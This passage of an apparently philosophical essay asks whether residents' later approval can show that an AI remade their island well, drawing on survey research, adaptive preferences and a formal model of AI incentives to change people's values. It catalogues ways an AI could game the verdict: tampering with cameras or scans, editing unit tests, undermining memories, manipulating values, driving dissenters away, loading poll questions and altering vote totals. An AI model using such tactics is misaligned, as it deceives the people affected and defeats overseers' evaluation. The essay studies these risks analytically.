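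If these groups had been two islands, both would have passed an approval test with a threshold of one half, and the results wouldn't have shown which supply was better. Status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, would explain why most people in each group preferred the supply they had. Weijers accepts that other explanations are possible. A household that has lived with power cuts for years may have bought a gas cooker and good torches, and may no longer mind the cuts much.

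The experience machine allows a sharper test because a researcher can reverse the starting point. Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine that they were already in the machine. In the scenario, quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), an official apologises because the machine should have gone to someone else. The student can stay and forget the conversation, or return to real life. One group learned nothing about that life. A second learned that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

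Weijers tried to remove the starting point altogether. His students advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed himself far more in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that this makes people choose between reality and a great deal of extra pleasure. He gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. For *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) surveyed people online about whether they would enter the machine themselves, and varied whether their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

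| Survey | The choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, students | Enter the machine (Nozick's version) | 84% |
| De Brigard, in The Chronicle of Higher Education | Leave the machine for a real life that the story doesn't describe | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for a rich artist's life in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, in Rowland | Advise Boris, who is happier in the machine | About 45% |
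| Rowland | Advise Boris, who is equally happy in both | 90% |
| Weijers, online | Enter the machine | 58% |
| Weijers, online | Enter it after family and friends have entered their own | 32% |

De Brigard concluded that people dislike giving up the life they have known, whether it is virtual or real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds that risk aversion may also play a part. His groups had only about 24 students each, so the gap between 54% and 50% amounts to about one student. The gap between those two groups and the prisoners is too large to dismiss that way, and it shows that people cared a great deal about what they would be moving to, not only about keeping the status quo.

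Weijers's student surveys suggest how much familiarity contributes to resistance to the machine. Support for it was about 40 percentage points higher in the version about Boris than in Nozick's. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 of these points, and choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounted for another 12. The last 12 came from splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality, so that neither was the status quo. Choosing for a stranger probably also weakens the pull of one's own life, so familiarity may account for more than 12 points, but it is unlikely to explain all of the resistance.

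Rowland's result suggests that people can value something that makes no difference to how their lives feel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers his study badly flawed because respondents couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked respondents to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. This answers much of the criticism, though some of the others may have thought the lives were otherwise equally good and chosen reality to break the tie.

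The philosopher Basil Smith suggests that De Brigard's results may instead reflect people's wish to keep particular things they value, such as their relationships, and not a general bias towards the familiar. Weijers's online survey takes up this explanation and partly supports it, since the share who would enter the machine rose from 42% to 68% when family and friends were out of reach in reality. If Smith is right, the islanders may not be biased, because wanting to stay with one's family isn't a bias, but such attachments are still weak evidence of which island is better.

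People also misjudge how a change would make them feel, a prediction psychologists call an affective forecast. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked junior professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused a permanent post. The professors expected a refusal to hurt for years, but those who had already been refused one were about as happy as those who got one. The professors making predictions were not the ones reporting outcomes, so the comparison isn't perfect. Gilbert, Wilson and their collaborators think people overlook how well they explain away disappointments and how much of life will go on as before.

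In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) had photography students choose one of two prints they had made to keep. Some could swap it later and others couldn't. Those who couldn't swap ended up liking their print more, and students didn't foresee this. By analogy, islanders with nowhere else to go might like their island more for that reason alone.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that researchers have exaggerated these errors. Researchers ask people to predict how they will feel about an event, then measure how happy they are in general, so the answers are bound to differ. Wilson and Gilbert maintain that the bias is real. If they are even partly right, the three-day week would please the resident less than its supporters hope and bother her less than she fears. If people adapt to most arrangements, residents of many different islands would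 report similar contentment.

The pollster can at least check for a bias toward the familiar. The EA Forum's *Reversal test* describes how Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene separately proposed asking people whether they would enter the experience machine, and whether they would leave it if they were already in it. They suspected that most people would say no to both. If the resident rejects a three-day work week, the pollster could ask her to imagine that she has always worked three days and that someone now proposes five. If she rejects that too, she should explain why each change is bad. The disruption of changing might be a good enough reason, but it wouldn't show that five days are better than three.

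### Acceptable without being best

A defender of the approval test can reply that nobody needs to live in the best possible world. People take a flat or a job without inspecting every other one in the city. Xiao and colleagues note that staying with a good enough option can be rational, because searching takes time and effort and the results of switching are uncertain. On this view, the resident only has to compare W with a standard, such as enough food, decent schools and freedom to speak her mind.

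But her standard may depend on what she is used to. If she grew up without clean water, she may count running taps as good enough and never ask for a dentist. Some standards depend less on experience. Constant pain is bad even for someone who has known nothing else, so an island without it meets a real requirement. The effort of searching is also a weaker reason to settle for good enough when an AI does the searching, since it could examine thousands of plans before moving any harbour.

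Other people's experience can also widen what someone is able to compare. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a short date with a man. Some saw his profile and photograph, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him. The second group predicted better, although people generally expect the profile to be more useful. This suggests that people curious about another way of life should ask someone who lives it, but for most alternatives to the present world there is nobody to ask.

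Trial periods would help with some changes, such as a three-day week, which the island could try for a year. A year is too short to try a different history of child-rearing, and one family can't try a different economy alone. Trials can also bias the verdict. Xiao and colleagues point out that shops offer free trials partly because the product becomes the new status quo, which customers then find hard to give up. A resident who liked the three-day week after a year might have found it better or might have got used to it.

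Simulation could let residents visit islands that nobody has built, if its designers could model an entire society accurately enough. Fiction is easier to produce, and a good novel about mood-sharing might convey the embarrassment of a family dinner better than a list of facts. But the novelist decides what happens at the dinner, and a real one may go differently.

Suppose these methods raised the number of alternatives the resident could properly compare from 9 to 49, out of the same hundred worlds. If W still came out best, the chance that she had missed a better world would fall from 90% to 50%, which is a large improvement but still a substantial risk. She should expect only about one better world among those she had not compared.

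Judges are more reliable when they reject a world for a defect they know about. The Londoner in 1800 didn't have to imagine ether to know that the pain was terrible. Similarly, a resident can condemn the 3,000 deaths in year four without designing a better island. To blame the AI for them, she also needs reason to think it could have prevented them. Evidence that it could have kept the old hospitals open for longer would be enough, even if she couldn't describe a complete alternative.

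Approval can support the claim that W is acceptable, provided the residents know the relevant facts and their standards aren't merely the product of low expectations. Older residents can also support the claim that W is better than year zero, at least for people like them. A resident's approval can't establish that W was the best island available, because she would have to know what the other islands were and how good they would have been. The 94% could therefore help show that an AI had kept a promise to build a decent island, but the residents would need other evidence that it had kept a promise to build the best island it could.

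### Who describes the alternatives

Someone has to prepare the longer lists, trials and simulations, and on the island this would probably be the AI. Whoever prepares them gains influence over the verdict, even without lying, by deciding what people compare. For example, when Weijers removed distractions from the story of the experience machine, support for plugging in rose by 16 points. Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Part of that rise may reflect a real difference between the two, since the pill changes how people feel but leaves them in touch with the world.

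Choosing which alternatives to mention may matter even more than how to word them. Suppose the AI knows all hundred worlds and truthfully describes nine that are worse than W. The residents will find that W is the best of the ten, but it could rank as low as 91st out of 100, with only those nine below it. If the AI drew the nine at random, the earlier calculation would apply again and a win would be good evidence that W was one of the better worlds. The residents would then need someone other than the AI to check that the draw was random and that the list of a hundred hadn't left out the best worlds.

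## Judges whose values the outcome has changed

Suppose an independent clerk draws the alternatives at random and describes each one honestly. The residents who read his list have still lived on the island for thirty years. One was a keen sailor in year zero but lost interest in boats after the AI filled in the harbour and built a fast railway. He now ranks the island above an alternative that kept its harbour. Although the clerk's comparison was fair, the resident's preferences have changed since year zero.

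An outcome includes the people who live in it, along with their tastes, beliefs and standards. In the notation of the approval test, the judges J are part of the world W. Approval can therefore rise because an AI gives people more of what they want, or because people come to want only what they have. Suppose the islanders have 100 wants and the AI meets 60 of them. Meeting the other 40 would raise the share of satisfied wants from 60% to 100%. If the islanders lost those 40 wants instead, then even if nothing more were provided, the share would also rise to 100%.

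An AI can gain approval by changing people's values without intending to deceive anyone. It might choose between plans by forecasting how many people will approve of each result. The railway plan may have the higher forecast partly because railway towns produce fewer sailors, and so fewer people who miss the harbour. The AI can choose the plan without knowing why the forecast is higher, and it never has to tell the sailor anything false.

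### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, opens with La Fontaine's fable of a starving fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green and fit only for louts. The chapter calls preferences that people form in this way "adaptive preferences".

Elster criticizes the form of utilitarianism on which society should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. On that view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. By the same reasoning, the sailor's indifference to boats doesn't show that he lost nothing when the AI filled in the harbour.

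La Fontaine is kinder to the fox, and ends by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. Elster also quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's attitude would be good Buddhism if he hadn't reached it through an illusion about the grapes. The sailor could resemble the fox or the Buddhist. He might insist that sailing was always miserable and that somebody drowned every month, in which case the island's old records could show that he was wrong. Or he might remember sailing accurately and no longer long for it, in which case no record would change his mind, and he may be better off without the longing.

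LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's term "adaptive preferences" refers only to a process in which people unconsciously relieve the discomfort of wanting what they can't have. The term implies nothing about whether they are objectively worse off. So the sailor's contentment could be good for him and still be poor evidence of the harbour's value, because he might have become just as content whatever that value was.

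According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, Elster is concerned with people who rationalise after the event, while the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are concerned with self-abnegation, where people in bad circumstances learn to ask for little. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, summarises the argument in debates about development that poor women in the Global South adapt to deprivation and oppression and may come to prefer conditions that don't help them flourish. If so, a survey would record them as satisfied. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

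The island has good clinics and decent schools, so its residents aren't poor in the usual sense, but they could still be deprived of something without noticing. If the AI ended elections in year two, for example, most residents under forty-five have never voted there, and few of them may feel deprived.

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes an extreme case of adaptation, in which almost everyone would approve of their society if asked. Its rulers grow embryos in bottles, sort them into castes and condition each caste to like the work it will do. While they sleep, Beta children hear a recorded voice saying how glad they are to be Betas, because Alphas have to work so hard. A drug called soma relieves whatever unhappiness remains.

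At one point a young woman, Lenina, says she is glad that she isn't an Epsilon, a member of the lowest caste. Her companion Henry answers that if she were one, her conditioning would have made her just as thankful not to be a Beta or an Alpha. Her gladness is therefore no evidence that a Beta's life is better than an Epsilon's.

Huxley's rulers condition people on purpose, but Lenina's approval would be no better as evidence if the same conditioning had come about through a series of accidents. Their purpose does make them more to blame, and a reader may think it is what makes the society so repellent. The novel doesn't show that conditioning this strong is possible, and the two rebels in its main plot suggest that even Huxley's rulers don't always succeed.

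### The case for listening anyway

People with adaptive preferences often have little power, which is a reason for a tester not to discount the votes of residents whose values the island has shaped. Critics of Nussbaum's approach object that it treats poor women as defective agents whose strongly held preferences don't count, and so excludes people whom others already exclude. A grandmother on the island would have every right to be annoyed if a panel of mainland experts told her that she was happy only because of her upbringing.

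Many adaptive preferences are also sensible. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that philosophers have wrongly dismissed many of them as sour grapes. Bruckner judges whether such a preference is rational by how the person herself appraises it. A footballer who loses a leg might come to love chess, know why he took it up, and be glad on reflection that he did. It would be odd to call his love of chess defective. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that few commentators would deny such preferences all moral significance.

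Bruckner's criterion works well for the chess player, whose accident changed what he could do but not the standards he uses to appraise his new hobby. It works less well when the same influence has shaped both the preference and the appraisal, as with Lenina, who would appraise her gladness at being a Beta and find nothing wrong with it.

Disqualifying everyone whose values have adapted would leave no judges. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research showing that preferences change with age, hunger, economic security and the tools people use. People often come to value an option more because they have chosen it. Even the wording of a question can help form the preference it is supposed to measure. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the figures are equivalent.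 The mainland experts were also shaped by where they grew up, and their dislike of the island has its own causes.

The islanders can question what the grandmother's contentment proves and still give her an equal vote on decisions such as whether to dig out the harbour again. They can also trust her when she says that her knee hurts or that the doctor came when she called, because she knows these things. Her testimony is weaker on questions where her answer depends on standards that the AI has altered, such as whether an island needs elections.

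### A model of people who change

Carroll and colleagues, whose stories of Alice and Bob came up earlier, state this problem mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a machine that makes one decision after another. The model has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

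The standard model has one fixed reward function, which amounts to assuming that the person judging the machine never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. They use θ for the person's state of mind, but since θ already stands for the approval test's threshold, let m stand for the mind instead. A DR-MDP then has five parts, ⟨S, M, A, T, R⟩:

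- S is the set of states that the outside world can be in.
- M is the set of states of mind that the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, m′ | s, m, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person's mind to m′, if they are now at s and m and the AI takes action a.
- R(s, a, s′; m) is the score that the person would give this step if her mind were in state m.

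When the sailor loses interest in boats, m changes, and under T the AI's actions can cause that change. A state of mind here includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how someone evaluates a step. Carroll and colleagues define it broadly because existing methods of learning what people want can't reliably distinguish a change in values from a new belief or hunger.

R can also score a step from a state of mind the person isn't in. For example, a man may firmly believe when sober that his friends should take his car keys if he gets drunk, but disagree once he is drunk. The same event then has two scores, so somebody has to decide which one counts.

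A policy is optimal with respect to m if it maximises the expected value of

Σ R(s(t), a(t), s(t+1); m), for t from 0 to H − 1,

with m held fixed throughout. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every state of mind that the person could reach. If the sailor would want a harbour whatever happened to him, his case isn't ambiguous and the AI should keep the harbour. If he wants one before the railway comes and not afterwards, no policy is best by both standards.

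Carroll and colleagues argue that treating the person's mind as just another fact about the world, like the weather, does not avoid the problem. A standard Markov decision process could then handle it, but someone would still have to choose whose score goes into the total at each step. The obvious choice is to use the person's current mind, but there are other options, and this one has serious faults.

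The model also defines influence. An AI's policy influences a person if the probabilities of how her mind will develop differ from what they would be if the AI did nothing. This includes side effects, so an AI rewarded purely for behaving at random would count as influencing people if its random acts happened to change them. Any plan to rebuild an island would count too, so the term does not imply blame. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence when every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

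### Bob's scores under three objectives

In the example of Bob, the AI can either show him conspiracy theories at each step, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob scores the two actions as follows.

| Bob's state of mind | Score for doing nothing | Score for influencing him |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

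Each version of Bob gives these scores even to steps that happen while he is in the other state. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the case is normatively ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could maximise in such cases. Three rely on earlier, uninfluenced or specially chosen states of mind. Another requires the AI to leave people's development unchanged, and a fifth requires it to benefit them by every standard they might come to hold. The remaining three are real-time, final and myopic reward.

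Real-time reward adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time of each action:

Σ R(a(t); m(t)).

Bob starts out natural. If the AI leaves him alone for H steps, the total is 10H. If it influences him at every step, he objects to the first action and scores it −100, but that action changes him, and he scores each later one 100. The total is then −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200. Over two steps, leaving him alone wins by 20 to 0. Over three steps, influencing him wins by 100 to 30, and over ten steps it wins by 800 to 100.

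Final reward uses Bob's state of mind at the end to score everything that happened:

Σ R(a(t); m(H)).

Of the eight objectives, scoring the whole process by the person's final values is the closest to post-hoc approval. This is a reasonable idea, since people often understand their lives better in retrospect, but it can reward the AI for changing the person's values. If the AI does nothing for one step, Bob is still natural at the end and scores its inaction at 10. If it influences him, he has already been influenced when he scores the step, and he gives it 100. Influence therefore scores higher even with a horizon of one, and over three steps the totals are 300 for influence and 30 for inaction. Natural Bob's score of −100 for influence is never counted, because Bob no longer has his natural values when the scoring takes place.

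Myopic reward counts only Bob's current score for the current step. While he is in his natural state, doing nothing scores 10 and influencing him scores −100, so the AI leaves him alone, no matter how many steps follow. But if a friend had already converted him, influence would score 100 and doing nothing −100, so the AI would keep feeding him conspiracy theories.

| Objective | One step: leave alone / influence | Three steps: leave alone / influence | Best policy over three steps for natural Bob |
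|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 10 / −100 | 30 / 100 | Influence him |
| Final reward | 10 / 100 | 30 / 300 | Influence him |
| Myopic reward | 10 / −100 | 10 / −100 at every step | Leave him alone |

Developers may already be training AI systems on something like final reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that when people compare a chatbot's answers, they judge each answer after reading it. An answer can win by changing the reader's frame of mind, whether by flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The parallel is loose because it requires every rater to return to the same frame of mind before each new answer.

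The approval test records a yes or a no, whereas final reward is a score out of 100. Bob says yes whether the AI leaves him alone or converts him, so his vote is the same for both outcomes. Across many people, the approval rate can still differ between the two. Suppose 80% of people approve when an AI leaves them alone, because some always want more from it, and 99% approve once it has influenced them. An AI that maximises approval will then influence them. An AI that only has to pass a 75% threshold has no such incentive, but passing doesn't show which policy it followed.

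All these totals treat influenced Bob's 100 as ten times natural Bob's 10, but it isn't clear that anyone can compare scores across states of mind in this way. Carroll and colleagues give another example, in which such comparisons go badly wrong. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in her changed state. The change raises both scores by 20, but she unambiguously prefers inaction in either state. Yet over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 in real-time reward, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Under final reward, influencing her earns more even over a single step, 20 compared with 5.

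A defender of real-time reward could say that −100 is too small, because natural Bob should make his penalty proportional to the number of years he will spend as a conspiracy theorist. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, natural Bob could increase his penalty again, and nothing in the model would stop the escalation.

### Long horizons and short ones

Bob's case might seem to depend on its particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward, under these conditions:

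- The model is finite, and nothing in it happens by chance.
- The person has exactly two possible states of mind, the original m₀ and the changed m₁.
- The only way into m₁ is an influencing action, which the AI takes in a state that it can reach.
- Once in m₁, the person can't go back.

Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run, s₀ the starting state and s′ the state just after the influencing action. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

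r̄(π, s′, m₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, m₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the person and ε is a fixed positive margin, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy influences her.

In the proof, reaching m₁ takes a limited number of steps, so the AI can lose only a limited amount of reward on the way. Afterwards it gains more than ε per step on average, which eventually outweighs the loss. Suppose the islanders would score their lives at 70 a year if the AI left their values alone. A re-education programme would lower the score to 20 a year for two years, then raise it to 72 a year for ever. The AI would lose 100 points and then gain 2 points a year, so it would break even after 52 years. An AI with a horizon of 60 years would go ahead for the sake of those 2 extra points a year, even though the islanders would hate the programme while it lasted.

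The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he recovers as soon as the AI stops. The calculation above shows that influencing him can still be optimal, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The theorem is about the best policy in a known model. It doesn't show that a real AI in training would find that policy, or that the influence would be harmful.

Giving AI systems short horizons is an obvious response, and it prevents some harmful influence but can encourage other kinds. An AI that plans three steps ahead can't carry out a scheme that needs ten, and a scheme that begins with a loss may not have time to make up for it. However, a system with a short horizon can also miss the harm its influence does later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a user's attention now but leaves her disillusioned with the whole service. A system that looks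 only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, even when honest headlines would be the better policy over a longer horizon. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Shortening a horizon can even create an incentive to influence people. In one of the paper's constructed cases, leaving a person alone scores 1 point per step. Influencing her scores -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step and eventually turning negative. Influence has the higher total only at horizons from 6 to 15, so an engineer who cut the horizon from 20 to 10 as a precaution would make influence optimal. In another case, admittedly contrived, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one.

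Engineers may not know how long their system's horizon is. For example, a recommender might pick one video at a time, choosing whichever has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. After each round, the engineers retrain the predictor on what viewers did next, so its predictions come to reflect which videos lead to long sessions. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads this seemingly myopic recommender to the same policy that long-term planning would have produced. Shortening the horizon also would not fix final reward in Bob's case, since influencing him already scores highest within a single step.

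### Manipulation and education

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which would make her energetic. While she is tired, she scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she is energetic, she scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is too tired to want it.

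Bob's and Diana's cases have the same states, actions, transitions and scores, so any objective that uses only the mathematics has to treat them alike. Yet many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has one right answer, it may be impossible to find from the formal structure. They imagine a single model in which the person might start out as either Bob or Diana. If the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, every objective gets one of the two cases wrong. The same numbers would also fit a boy who hates his reading lessons but is grateful for them as a man.

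Not everyone will share these intuitions, and the paper notes that the trainer might be paternalistic. A tired woman may have good reasons for staying on the sofa. A stronger objection is that the model leaves out the facts that matter. Bob comes to believe false things, while Diana just has more energy. If the model recorded whether an influence works through false beliefs, the two cases would no longer be identical.

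Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant, especially for a system that influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics. They also admit that their model can't directly represent a preference about being changed. The sailor might not care which hobbies he ends up with, as long as the AI doesn't choose them for him, and a score for a single action doesn't quite capture that preference.

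I think adding facts about false beliefs would settle Bob's case. It wouldn't settle the sailor's, because nobody misled him.

His present approval can't show whether the railway broadened his tastes or merely wore down his resistance. To decide that, someone has to examine how his tastes changed.

Kanwal and Tran propose to judge AI systems by how people's preferences develop under their influence. They want that development to be coherent, grounded in evidence, protected against manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. They point out that institutions already shape preferences deliberately, as when schools try to teach fairness and tolerance or public health campaigns try to make smokers want to quit.

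Requiring endorsement on reflection makes the test circular again, because an AI that changes what people want may also change what they endorse when they think it over. The conditions about evidence and manipulation are more useful, because a tester can check them without relying on the changed person's word. Suppose the island's AI persuaded most smokers to quit, and they now approve of what it did. Their approval adds little by itself, but a tester could find out whether the AI told them the truth and could also examine their lungs, which a change of attitude alone would not improve.

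## How an AI could control the verdict

A tester needs scans to examine the former smokers' lungs, and the AI runs the island clinics that take them. An AI that chooses whatever wins the most approval might alter the scans or convince the smokers that healthy lungs don't matter. Or it might cure the smokers and tell everyone about it. Only some of these actions would make the smokers' approval worthless as evidence.

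### What counts as manipulation

An AI that publishes the number of deaths in year four is informing the islanders. If it argues that closing the old hospitals early prevented more deaths than it caused, and gives figures they can check, it is persuading them. If it teaches them enough statistics to find the mistakes in its own argument, it is educating them. According to *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021), manipulation gets people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Good arguments and threats do that too, and philosophers disagree about what sets manipulation apart from them.

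The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates influence that is neither argument nor threat with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has no good reasons left to give her. He could exaggerate, nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his.

On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a version in which manipulation is hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily detect. An AI that quietly dropped every story about the hospital closures from the island's news would manipulate readers in this sense. But most people would also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are hard to miss.

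Noggle's own account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator considers faulty, such as guilt over something harmless. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and accepts that it explains many standard cases, but rejects it. One difficulty on the island is that the account requires a manipulator with opinions about what people ought to believe and feel. The AI may have no such opinions and may have learned only that approval rises by four points when residents see pictures of year zero before a poll.

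Other philosophers describe manipulation as a kind of pressure. This fits Irving's threat to sulk but not a doctored scan, which pressures nobody.

Some cases are hard to classify on any account. Survival and death figures can sway people differently even when they are equivalent. Suppose the AI tells the islanders that 97% of the population survived the hospital closures, when it could have said that 3,000 people out of 100,000 died. Both statements are true, and the AI has to phrase the figure somehow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that necessity is a doubtful excuse. A man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door. The AI could at least give both figures and toss a coin to decide which comes first.

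The pollster doesn't need to settle the definition, because he only wants to know how well the 94% approval reflects the quality of the island. He can ask whether an influence would have raised approval just as much on a worse island. Doctored scans fail this check because they would have raised it just as much, but a clinic visit that residents arrange themselves passes, since a bad clinic would put them off. An influence can also fail without any manipulation, as when a week of sunshine before the poll puts everyone in a good mood.

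### Five points of attack

An AI could change the evidence that judges see, the conclusions they draw from it, their values, who counts as a judge, or the question the judges are asked.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes how an AI system could falsify the evidence people use to judge its actions. An AI model predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible series of actions, and a planning program picks the series whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some series of actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans whatever is really happening. The model may contain the information that the cameras no longer work, but a person watching the footage cannot detect the tampering.

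The obvious remedy is to train the model to answer questions about what is happening off camera, but *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains how this could go wrong. The model might learn to translate its own picture of the world into terms that people understand, or it might become a "human simulator", which answers with what a person would conclude from the same observations. Suppose a tester asks whether the fish in the island's new harbour are alive. While the camera works, a translator and a simulator give the same answer, so training on cases that people can check for themselves may reward both equally. But if the fish are dead and the AI has covered the lens with a screen showing live ones, the translator says that they are dead and the simulator says that they are fine.

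More sensors won't help if the AI can tamper with all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) considers AI systems that subvert several measurements at once to make a result look good when it isn't. For example, developers may reward a coding model when its code passes unit tests, short programs that check whether the code works. The model can sometimes earn the reward by changing the tests so that they pass, without doing the task. The paper supplies four datasets for developing ways to detect tampering, in the hope that the model's own knowledge of what it did will reveal the tampering.

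An AI can also change what people conclude from the evidence without altering the evidence itself. Suppose a resident remembers that her mother died in year four because the nearest hospital had closed. Her doctor, her newspaper and her daughter's history teacher all rely on the AI, and they tell her that the hospital was still open then. After a while she may stop trusting her memory, as Tonya does when Irving makes her doubt her own judgment. Or the AI may tell her nothing false but hide the hospital's records among forty thousand other files.

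An AI could also manipulate people's values. The railway changed the sailor's tastes as a side effect, but an AI seeking approval could search for the changes in taste that would win that approval most easily.

Yudkowsky gives an example of an attack on the list of judges. He imagines a device that grants wishes by resetting time until an outcome fits what its owner specified. A man uses it to get his mother away from the centre of a burning building, and the device blows up the building. The device almost always resets a future in which its owner presses its Emergency Regret Button, so it should avoid anything that would upset him enough to press it. But as the building explodes, the man reaches for the button, and a flaming beam falls on him before he can press it.

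The device treats a future where its owner is dead the same as one where he has no regrets, because nobody presses the button in either. It does this without consciousness or malice. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that the story isn't about what a superintelligent AI would fail to understand. An AI might correctly predict that the man would have pressed the button and still drop the beam.

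The AI could also remove judges without killing them. Suppose 60,000 of the island's 100,000 residents approve. If the AI makes life so unpleasant for the other 40,000 that 36,170 of them emigrate, approval rises from 60% to 94% although nobody has changed their mind. To reach 94% by adding residents instead, the AI would have to bring in about 567,000 people who all approve.

The AI could also get a favorable verdict more easily by choosing the question. Residents who say yes to "Are you glad that the island has good clinics?" might say no to "Should the AI have ended elections?" It could also hold the poll during the week of the harvest festival, when residents are likely to be in a good mood. If it runs the software that counts the votes, it could simply change the total.

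Some of these attacks are easier to catch than others. Anyone can read a loaded question, and an investigator can find the emigrants and interview them. A camera that shows the wrong fish is harder to expose, but a diver could check. Changed values may be the hardest to detect from the islanders' own reports, because people who have come to like something new have no reason to complain.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

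In the attacks described so far, an AI interferes with a test of a world that already exists. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Armstrong, 2014) considers an earlier stage, in which people inspect possible futures and choose one. Armstrong imagines an evil superintelligent AI that can only propose worlds, each with a plan for creating it. If people approve a world, the plan creates it exactly as described. Safeguards keep the AI honest at every step, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to propose.

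The AI would try to design a siren world, one that wins a human inspector's approval while containing suffering in details too complex for any human mind to follow. At first the world might look strange and rather frightening to the inspector, but intriguing enough to examine more closely. As he explores it, he finds his vaguest ideas about a good life confirmed and feels that he is coming to understand his own values. Whenever he has a doubt, he soon finds an answer to it.

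What the AI has to get past are the inspection criteria. Armstrong includes in these the inspector's values, the measures he uses to summarise what he sees, the ways he follows up a first impression, and any clever tricks he has for finding out what is really going on. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A future world is far more complicated than any set of inspection criteria.
2. So some terrible worlds satisfy the criteria.
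3. Worlds that are as good as possible at satisfying the criteria are unlikely to be the worlds that are as good as possible to live in.
4. A search through all possible worlds for the highest score will find the worlds that are best at satisfying the criteria.
5. So the search will probably choose a world that is good at seeming good, and this world may be terrible.

Armstrong uses the evil AI only to show that siren worlds, which are as bad as possible beneath their disguise, are possible. Since they are possible, an unrestricted search can find one that nobody designed. He thinks the search is more likely to find a marketing world, which impresses inspectors as much as possible and contains no deliberate evil. Anything in it that doesn't help impress them may have gone to ruin.

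Complexity alone doesn't show that a terrible world could pass inspection. Suppose a million yes-or-no facts describe the island and an inspection settles a thousand of them. Each possible report then fits 2^999,000 different islands. The inspection therefore can't single out one island, but the remaining facts might all be trivial, such as the colour of each front door.

The size of a world is also not enough to hide much suffering. If 1% of the residents are in agony and an inspector examines 500 residents at random, the chance that he misses every sufferer is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Fooling him would require sufferers who look happy, or a list of residents that omits them. A superintelligent designer might manage either. It is less clear how often a search without such a designer would turn up these worlds.

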